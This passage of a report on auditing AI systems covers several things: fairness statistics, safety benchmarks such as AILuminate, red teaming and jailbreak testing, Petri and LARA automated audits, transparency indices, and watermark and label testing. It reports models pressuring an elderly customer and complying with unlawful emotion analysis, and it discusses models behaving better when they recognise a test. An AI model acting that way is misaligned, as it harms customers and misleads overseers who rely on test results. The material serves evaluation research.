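The formula can be applied even when the two groups' inputs differ. Paired prompts are identical apart from the marker, so a gap that exceeds chance must come from the marker. If the auditor uses real customers' messages instead, one group may ask about unpaid bills more often, so it should hear about the hardship plan more often. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which applies demographic parity to language models that platforms use as classifiers, points to equalized odds as an alternative. Equalized odds compares the groups only among cases with the same correct answer, so the auditor has to know the correct answers.

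Tests for unequal performance also need correct answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) examines a filter that scores online comments for toxicity. The auditor uses comments that people have already labelled to measure how well the filter separates toxic comments from harmless ones, separately for comments about white people and comments about Black people. The difference between the two results measures unfairness. A filter could flag comments about both groups equally often and still fail this test if it made more mistakes on comments about one group.

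To test a model across languages, testers likewise ask the same questions in each language and compare the shares of correct answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Bad translations, rather than the model, can cause a gap, so this work needs native speakers.

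### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose a tester sends n independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about a million failures in a billion conversations.

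This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the conversations. Many safety tests use deliberately provocative prompts, which probably cause more failures than ordinary ones. If only one conversation in a thousand resembled the test prompts, and the others were harmless, the number of failures would fall from a million to a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 ideas provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate tests.

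Small differences between groups are expensive to detect. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per group is:

> n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The tester needs roughly 9,800 prompts per group to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 52%, but fewer than 400 per group to distinguish 50% from 60%.

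Testing six groups in ten languages would take about 588,000 prompts for a single task. Comparing five of the groups with the sixth in every language makes 50 comparisons, and two or three of them will probably show a "significant" gap by chance. A stricter threshold avoids this but requires even more prompts.

Auditors can reduce the number of queries they need by using paired prompts, because most of the variation between requests cancels out. If only one pair in ten gets different scores, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect the two-point gap. *Audit Me If You Can* proposes actively choosing the most informative queries when the budget is limited. In simulated audits of small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that adding queries and computing power improved estimates of the gap more than deeper access to the model did.

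Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Governments have shared some of the work of testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise that tested two models in ten languages, for which members produced 6,000 new translated prompts. The exercise was useful, but with 600 prompts per language it could reveal only fairly large gaps.

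### A benchmark for harmful content

AILuminate is probably the most developed public benchmark for harmful content. MLCommons, a non-profit association with many industry members, runs it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate, self-harm, defamation and breaches of privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some ask for harmful material outright, and others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. A jury of AI models labels each reply as violating the rules or not, and people check a small share of the labels.

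MLCommons grades a system mostly by comparing it with a reference, which is the worse score of the two small, openly available models that do best on the test. A system is "Very Good" if it produces less than 0.5 times as many violating replies as the reference, "Good" if it produces 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it produces more than 1.5 but less than three times as many, and "Poor" if it produces at least three times as many. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference. For example, if the reference is 120 violating replies, a system with 100 is "Good" and one with 400 is "Poor", while "Excellent" requires 12 or fewer.

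The grades for single hazards are less certain because each is based on 1,000 prompts. With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.3%, so even a perfect score on hate could not establish that the rate was below 0.1%.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems. Four are rated "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Two Mistral models are rated "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their output, so a deployer who removed the filter could not rely on the better grade.

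The programme has since grown to 59,624 test prompts and 109 models across all its benchmarks, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The benchmarks now include French and Chinese tests and a draft test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Stanford HAI notes that nearly every system scored lower under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. The draft results identify the models only by number, so a buyer can't tell which ones withstood the attempts.

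Contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data, is a problem for any benchmark. To guard against it, MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of its graders secret, and holds further prompts in reserve to replace the old ones. This is a good defence, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the secret prompts are any good. They have to trust MLCommons, whose working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make models that MLCommons has tested.

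A smaller weakness is that the practice prompts come from the same pool as the official ones, so a developer that trains against them could improve its grade more than its safety. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announces a programme with practice tests to guide tuning, official tests, and a simple risk label for buyers. The label would be more credible if the official test included some prompts from suppliers who had no part in the practice set.

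### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects what people take it to measure. AILuminate's grades are easy to misread. Version 1.0 does not test for bias. For medical, legal and financial questions, graders look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true, so a dangerous mistake with a disclaimer passes. The score counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded "Excellent".

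A suite of benchmarks can fill some of these gaps. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five. One of them, BBQ, tests for social bias with questions about two people from different groups. In many of these questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a model loses points if it guesses the stereotyped person. Another, XSTest, penalises models that refuse harmless requests. But according to Stanford HAI, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on the suite, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

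*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, tries to link benchmark scores to the EU AI Act. It breaks six principles of the Act down into technical requirements and assigns benchmarks to each requirement. For instance, the principle of non-discrimination leads to a requirement called "absence of bias", which BBQ and a second benchmark measure. The software is open source, so anyone with access to a model can run it. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, applied the first version to 12 language models and found critical shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks.

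The developers are now replacing benchmarks in the suite that have become too easy or contaminated. Of the 27 benchmarks on the current list, nine measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding, four deal with bias or discrimination, and one tests whether a model is honest about being an AI. None is listed under privacy, although privacy is one of the six principles.

A high COMPL-AI score does not establish legal compliance. Many of the Act's duties concern documents, risk management and the marking of output, which nobody can check by asking a chatbot questions. The suite is more useful as a first screening, which can help an auditor decide where to look more closely.

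Researchers have also begun to audit the benchmarks themselves. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists ways a benchmark can mislead its users, beginning with problems that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor found in their own work. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. These methods can expose a bad test, but they don't show which harms should be tested for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Existing benchmarks add to that danger because testers may be tempted to focus on what those benchmarks already measure.

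### Testing the product in its setting

Testing the finished product for a specific purpose is probably the best answer to weak validity. Invented facts, for example, may be far less acceptable in a hospital system than in an internal helpdesk. Singapore tried this kind of testing in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, the test had to be technical rather than a review of procedures, and an outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

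*Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that the pilot matched 16 specialist testers with 17 companies and public bodies in 10 industries. According to TechNode Global, the pilot found that risks often depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation, which makes it hard to choose the right tests. The organisers recommend involving subject experts throughout. Singapore EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* adds that people were essential at every stage, including interpreting the results. A permanent successor to the pilot, described in the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has run since July 2025.

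These case studies are more useful for learning how to test AI products than for judging how safe those products are in general. Participation was voluntary, and companies with something to hide had little reason to take part. Because the tests were tailored, a buyer also can't compare a hospital's test with a bank's the way they could compare two AILuminate grades.

### Human red teaming and leaked data

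Human red teaming is tailored testing in which the testers act as adversaries. The organiser recruits people who know the subject, such as nurses for a medical chatbot or native speakers for a language that benchmarks cover poorly, and gives them a goal. The testers adapt each attempt to the system's last reply and save the conversation. Someone else then scores the conversations against written criteria and repeats the successful attacks to see how reliably they work.

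Red teaming, in which testers adapt their attacks to a particular model, can reveal much more than a fixed list of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert working this way would get substantially more unsafe replies than their AILuminate benchmark does. But red teamers search for failures, so their success rate doesn't show how often customers encounter them. A team that finds no failures may have lacked time or skill, so its report should give the hours spent, the testers' expertise and the kinds of attack they tried.

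Testers use similar techniques to look for privacy leaks. To find out whether a model memorised personal data, the tester gives it the beginning of a document that was probably in the training data and checks whether it continues with the right address or phone number. The tester needs a control group of invented people, because language models readily produce plausible phone numbers for anyone. The tester also has to turn off web search, since the model could otherwise look the number up.

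A product can also leak what its users tell it. To check for this, a tester can open two accounts, enter an invented reference number in one, and try to extract it from the other. If the number appears, the product leaks user data, and because the number is invented, the test puts no real person's data at risk. A test that finds no leak is less conclusive, particularly for training data, because an outsider rarely knows which personal details the developer collected.

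### AI models as testers

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models to do the work. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses three models. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditor model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the replies of any software tools. The target model responds as it would to a customer. A judge model then reads the transcript and grades how much the target showed the behaviour being tested, such as flattering the user.

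A person starts the process with a short "seed" instruction about what to look for. Petri 2.0 came with 181 of these. The auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, as a human red teamer would.

The research foundation Aithos used Petri to build LARA, a public tool that tests whether AI agents break EU law. Each of its ten scenarios gives the agent a task that it can complete only by violating a particular provision of the AI Act or the EU's data-protection law. In one, an elderly customer worries about routine messages from a device, and the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to everybody. Three AI judges read the conversation and the legal text, then decide whether the agent complied with the law.

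In more than 3,000 runs in 2026, the average compliance rates of twelve leading models ranged from 7% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best. All twelve models pressed an elderly customer to buy, and all agreed when a manager asked them to analyse employees' emotions from their workplace messages.

These results are a serious warning to companies that assume a model will refuse unlawful instructions, but Aithos itself says that the percentages allow comparisons between models and do not predict conduct in real use. The auditor's job was to overcome the target's resistance, and it could read the target's private reasoning. The targets also had no instruction to obey the law, which a sensible deployer might include. Some of the conduct may not have broken the AI Act, whose ban on exploiting vulnerable people requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A court might not find either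 in an unnecessary €13 upgrade.

The results of automated audits also depend on the auditor's skill. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the behaviour an auditor model elicits can vary with the background material it is given. An audit that found no problems might therefore have found some with better preparation. Testers can partly address this by giving the auditor examples of attacks that worked before, and by publishing its instructions so that others can try to improve them.

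### Can an AI grader be trusted?

AI graders make mistakes, and these matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that 12 of 12,000 replies break the rules, and that the grader catches all 12 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. It would report about 132 violations, about 120 of them false alarms, and the system's violation rate would appear to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

Ghosh and colleagues regard grader error as the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They tuned their graders to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to more false alarms. These affect the relative grades less, because the reference system is subject to the same false alarms. They affect the "Excellent" grade more, because it uses an absolute threshold of 0.1% instead of a comparison with the reference system.

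Aithos reports that LARA's AI verdicts matched human ones 96.7% of the time. Errors of that size cannot explain the difference between 7% and 54%, but they would make a failure rate of 0.1% impossible to measure. The judges came from three of the model families being tested, and one judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also the best performer. Human review of the original results reduces the concern about bias, but anyone else who runs the tool has to review their own results.

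Agreement is lower where the question is less clear-cut. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, to see whether the models support or undermine people's learning, health and relationships. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the AI judge. The models' ranking also changed with the weight given to each measure, and choosing those weights is a value judgement that better graders would not settle.

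The main remedy is for testers to have people label a random sample of replies, then publish both kinds of grader error and correct the result for them. In a bias test, testers should also hide names and other group markers from the grader. Otherwise, a grader that reacts to the names could create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

Some researchers prefer to compare models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that Petri's absolute scores shift with the mix of seed instructions, while relative scores remain informative. Relative scores are good enough for choosing between two chatbots, but an audit with a pass mark needs an absolute score, and for that there seems to be no substitute for checking the grader's scores against people's.

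### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, and its score would then overstate its safety. Simulations are especially vulnerable to this because they often look artificial. For example, a simulated mailbox may hold only the three emails that the plot requires. A score can also understate safety, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may go along with something it would refuse in real life. This could account for some of the failures in LARA.

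Testers can make the simulation more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studies two ways to do this with Petri: giving the auditor more computing power during the test, and surrounding the target with the kind of software it would have in real use. LARA's judges also record whether the target's output mentions that it may be in a test, so readers can look at those runs separately. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and access to its internals may help testers detect this.

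Simple tests are less exposed to this problem. An ordinary question about an unpaid bill contains few clues that it is a test, whatever name the customer gives, and an auditor can make it more natural by starting from messages that real customers sent. Given the paired design, I expect little distortion in such a test.

### Results that expire

Published grades go out of date quickly. All 15 systems on MLCommons' English list date from 2024, so the list is little help to someone choosing a chatbot in December 2026.

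Testers can run the test again whenever the company changes the product, which takes little effort if the test is automated. However, they need many prompts to notice that a rare failure has become more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester needs about 23,500 prompts for each version. AILuminate's official test contains just over half that many, so testers could easily miss a doubling of harm.

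Tests change as well. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI warn that scores from the old and new versions of COMPL-AI are not comparable, even for benchmarks that kept their names, because the new version evaluates some answers differently. Running both versions on the same models for a while would show how much of a change in scores comes from the test rather than the model. Human red teaming is too expensive to repeat for every model update, but testers can save the attacks that worked and rerun them automatically.

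## How are disclosures and content labels checked?

Sending prompts to a chatbot can reveal whether it treats two customers equally, but not whether its developer paid for the books in the training data. On matters like that, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Suppose a developer posts this statement on its website:

> We trained the model on licensed books and public web pages. Some of the pages contain personal information.

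An outsider can usually tell by reading whether a required statement exists and is detailed enough to use. Checking whether it is true is much harder, because most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Labels on AI-generated content are easier to check, since anyone can generate a picture and look for the mark.

### Scoring what companies publish

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have scored large developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A "foundation model" is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The index lists 100 pieces of information, and a company earns one point for each it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assigns 34 points to what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 to the model and its tests, and 36 to its use after release.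 To earn the point for web crawling, for instance, a company must name its crawler and explain how site owners can opt out.

Some companies fill in a report for the researchers, and the researchers compile reports on the other companies from public sources. Two researchers then score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its provisional score and can object to it or publish more information, a step that raised the average score by nearly ten points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into responding.

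The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest result in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not judge whether any overlap had inflated the results.

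The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much less companies disclose. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

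Part of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%.

The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of its indicators to 41 entries for models whose weights anyone can download. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. When they compared successive releases within model families, the score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in only six. A stable score can also hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained three points and lost three others. Only two of the 41 entries met the indicator on the mix of languages in the training data. Knowing that mix would help an auditor investigate why a chatbot performs worse in some languages.

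Scores like these depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The 39 models tested averaged 64%, much higher than in the Index, although the two also cover different models.

A high score is not evidence of good conduct, because a company could earn the Index's point on data workers by truthfully reporting very low wages. A company with good practices could also score low because it doesn't disclose them. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores developers' public disclosures, includes the same caution about its own results.

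### Grading the EU's training-data summaries

The Index covers voluntary disclosure, but the EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the official template for these summaries into 242 checks. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details becomes two checks. An evaluator scores each check 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), then multiplies the score by a weight for importance.

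Each check assesses one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score. Each score gets a letter grade.

In January 2026 they could find only five documents to grade, one of which Microsoft had not actually labelled as the required summary:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
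|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document and answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it obeys privacy law. The researchers found no such document from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although several of these companies had released new models since the duty began in August 2025. Open Future had already complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI's and Google's model cards described the training data only very briefly.

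The framework is good at exposing a badly completed form, but it can miss false answers. If a developer answers that it used no customer data, the follow-up questions no longer apply and don't count against it, so a developer that gave this answer falsely could get full marks for the section. Although "correctness" is one of the six qualities, an evaluator who has only the document can catch contradictions and misplaced answers but not a lie that is consistent with the rest of the document.

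More developers have published summaries since. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same team, reports those counts as of 7 August, days after the EU could begin to impose fines. The Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. Because both numbers rose, part of the increase in summaries probably comes from a wider search. The Act requires no central register, so the team had to search model repositories, legal pages and technical reports.

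Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* lists which large developers had used the official template by about mid-2026. Google had used it for Gemini 3 Pro, Meta for Muse Spark and OpenAI for GPT-5.5. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had instead described their training data in ordinary prose. The list had only 11 models, far fewer than the Lab found in August, so some of the missing developers may have filed since.

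Even a complete summary gives limited detail. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", and the template asks for the size of the data only in broad bands. The Commission does not plan to compare summaries with the data itself, so someone outside the Commission has to notice when a summary is false. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit at the level of content, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel.

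### Three disclosure fallacies

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers expect too much of AI data disclosures. They identify three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap between a disclosure rule and its purpose. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is one of their main examples.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain personal information. The imaginary developer discloses in its statement that some of its web pages do. But a woman who described her illness on a public forum still can't tell whether her posts are among them. To find out, she would need a way to submit a post and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this "membership access", and AB 2013 does not require it. An author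 also can't learn from the statement which books the developer licensed.

The enforcement gap is the lack of any means to ensure that required disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with food labels, which officials struggle to police even though food is much easier to test. A laboratory can measure the sugar in jam, but nobody can analyse a finished model and recover a list of the data it was trained on. Complaints may therefore have to come from data workers or suppliers who know that a disclosure is wrong.

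Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. They cite research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. This objection seems weaker for training data disclosures than for food labels, because the most likely readers are publishers, privacy groups and journalists rather than shoppers. A publisher that finds its website on a list of scraped domains can complain or sue. But this works only if the list names individual websites, so closing the specification gap would also help with the impact gap.

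### Was this text in the training data?

An outsider who suspects that a disclosure about training data is false can test whether the data included a particular text. The simplest method is to give the model the opening of the text and have it continue, as in the tests for leaked personal data. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, the training data almost certainly included that passage.

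A more sensitive method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. The tester calculates how much the text "surprises" the model on average:

> surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all earlier words)

Here T is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. (Models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Texts from the training data tend to get lower scores than similar texts outside it. The method needs grey-box access to see these probabilities, and many chat products show only the reply.

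A low score means little without a fair comparison, because clichés and simple sentences score low with any model. It would be misleading, for example, for a newspaper to compare its old articles with ones it published after the model's training ended. The newer articles mention people and events that could not have been in the training data, so they would score higher even if the model had never been trained on the old ones.

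Publishers can prepare a much better test in advance. Suppose a newspaper writes two versions of one sentence in each of 100 articles, tosses a coin each time to choose which to print, and keeps the other secret. A model that was not trained on the articles should assign the printed version a higher probability about half the time. If a model does so for 65 of the articles, the newspaper has good evidence that the model was trained on them, because chance alone would produce a count of 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

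A test that finds a newspaper's articles in a model's training data doesn't show how they got there. The developer might have scraped the newspaper's site, bought an archive, or collected copies from other sites. Shen and colleagues also stress that a negative result proves little. A model can memorise a text without repeating it, and even determined attackers cannot extract everything it trained on. The test also can't distinguish between copies of a text that appears in many sources, such as a famous speech posted on thousands of pages.

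Membership tests are best at disproving specific denials. If a developer claims that it used no articles from a newspaper, one convincing test can refute the claim. If the developer claims that its list of sources is complete, an outsider has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Shen and colleagues say that it is very difficult to verify completeness without knowing which texts to test.

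### What only the developer's records can settle

Auditors can't check some claims by testing the model, because the facts behind them leave no trace in it. For example, a licensed book and a pirated copy with the same words have the same effect on training. Auditors also can't learn from prompting the model whether people consented to the use of their data, whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported, or whether its crawler followed websites' requests not to be crawled. To check these claims, they need contracts, payment records, crawler logs and the stored training data.

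With those records, the auditor can pick a source listed in the statement and look for the matching files and licence. This detects sources that the developer named but did not use, or used without the permission it claimed. To find sources that the developer left out, the auditor can also draw a random sample of the files and check that each one belongs to a listed source.

If 300 randomly chosen files all come from listed sources, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that unlisted sources make up less than about 1% of the files. In a collection of ten billion files, that could still be up to 100 million, so the auditor should also search for particular collections that people have complained about.

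This procedure assumes that the developer provided the data it actually used. Cryptographic proofs may eventually help show which dataset a model was trained on, but for now the auditor has to compare records and interview the staff who made them.

### Testing marks on images and video

Provenance marks show that AI made or altered a file, and outsiders can test them without the developer's help. Many generators attach signed metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Others hide a watermark in the content itself, as Google does with SynthID, or put a visible logo on it.

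The tester generates files with a known tool, notes the version and date, and uses public detectors to look for marks. The tester then checks whether the marks survive cropping, compression, screenshots, or being uploaded to a social network and downloaded again. The tester should also run ordinary photographs through the same detectors to count false alarms, because a detector that flagged every file would otherwise get a perfect score.

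*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 image generators before the EU's marking requirement took effect. Only 19 put a machine-readable mark in their images, and nine added a visible one.

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty, and requires providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector. Later that month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human-rights organisation WITNESS tested 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six detectors recognised all the images from its own company's generator, although a detector should find its own company's marks easily.

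A company can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. The Commission has judged the code adequate, but *Watermarking* (2026) points out that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An auditor still has to test the marks.

### Do platforms show the labels?

Most people will never open a checking tool, so marks help them mainly if social networks turn them into visible labels. Indicator's October 2025 audit, *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, found that five platforms labelled only 169 of 516 AI-generated posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

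Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They made 17 files with ten generators, uploaded them from an empty account and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
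| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the testers used different generators, but Instagram seems to have improved. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose content it had mostly missed in March. YouTube may have got worse at labelling OpenAI content. IPTC, a news-industry standards body, summarised the March audit in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which reports that YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content. In September YouTube missed the one OpenAI video it received, though a single file is weak evidence.

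Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, but the hidden watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect generally survived. Anyone who saves a video from one network and posts it on another may therefore remove its metadata without meaning to. Only TikTok consistently added its own marks.

Uploading known files shows how platforms treat content that still has its marks. To see what users encounter, the researchers collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be from about 20% to 47%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, since they counted a post only when they saw clear signs of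 AI or other manipulation.

Some labels are also easy to overlook. About 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. None of this establishes that a platform broke the law, because EU law lists prominent labels as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but does not strictly require them. The researchers uploaded only AI-generated files, so they also couldn't measure false alarms.

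### Watermarks in text

Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which a secret key makes some words slightly more likely whenever the model has several suitable next words. A detector with the same key then counts how often the favoured words appear. Google has used its method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all new Claude models would carry a watermark based on it.

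In a simplified version, the key favours half of all words at each step. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take seven. The probability of getting 130 or more by chance is below one in 10,000. But if the text is computer code, the model might have a real choice at only 20 of the 200 steps. Even if it picks a favoured word at 13 of those, the expected total is only 103, which is within the normal range for unmarked text.

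Nemecek and colleagues found this weakness when they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. Detection on code was close to random guessing. The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered the correctness of one model's code by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. They also cite earlier work in which the watermark mostly survived light edits but not thorough rewording.

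False alarms are a greater concern for text than for pictures, because a school or employer may punish someone whose writing is wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 500 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 475 of them and 95 human-written ones, so one in six flagged essays is human-written. A company's detector may do much better or worse. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has published the calibration of the detector it uses.

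Their results also come from the published method, not from Gemini or Claude as customers use them. Outsiders can check some claims about the real products. For example, Anthropic promised that its watermark adds no hidden characters, and people who have inspected Claude's text agree. But to measure how the watermark affects the quality of Claude's answers, testers would need matching answers with and without it, which only Anthropic can supply.

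Outside experiments cannot settle whether Anthropic is right that the watermark cannot identify a person or organisation. The published method adds no information about users, but a company could secretly give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that matches. Because the output would look the same to an outsider either way, only an auditor who could inspect how the company creates and assigns its keys could tell the difference.

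## How much access do auditors need?

Besides a chatbot's replies, auditors want to see watermark keys, model internals, training data and company files. Companies object that this would endanger trade secrets, private data and the models themselves. Both sides have argued mainly from principle, but in November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published measurements of the benefit of deeper access in three simulated audits.

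### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss too much. This auditor sees only the combined behavior of the model and its filters, and the filters may hide the model's bad behavior. Asking the model to explain a reply helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

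Access to internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is difficult to get from prompts alone. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Thousands of balanced replies don't rule out a slanted one later. But if the auditor finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activations, the model probably can't adjust its answers to them. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether harmful abilities are only dormant, because a little extra training sometimes brings them back.

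Records from outside the model help auditors decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, auditors can test the model for that group's likely biases. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful material and child abuse material that others had overlooked.

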